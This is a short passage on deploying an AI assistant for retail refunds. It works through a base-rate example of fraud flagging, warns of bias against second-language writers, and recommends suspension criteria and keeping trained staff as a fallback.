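Suppose a manager wants the assistant to flag customers who seem dishonest. Of 10,000 refund claims, 100 are fraudulent. The assistant flags 90% of the fraudulent claims, but also 5% of the honest ones. It catches 90 fraudsters and wrongly flags 495 honest customers, who make up about 85% of everyone it flags.

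The assistant might wrongly suspect some groups of honest customers more than others. It might, for instance, mistake the style of people writing in a second language for evasiveness. The retailer doesn't record its customers' first languages, so it would have trouble detecting this, and the customers would probably never learn why their refunds were slow. A limit on the error rate would do little good if nobody could measure the rate for the people most affected. The retailer should reject this use and rely on opening the parcels, because that check doesn't depend on how a customer writes.

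For the tasks it still plans to give the assistant, the retailer should decide before launch which results would make it suspend them, and give someone outside the customer service department the power to do so. It should also keep enough trained clerks to take the work back. If it has dismissed them all, it may have to leave a dangerous assistant running because nobody else can answer the mail.
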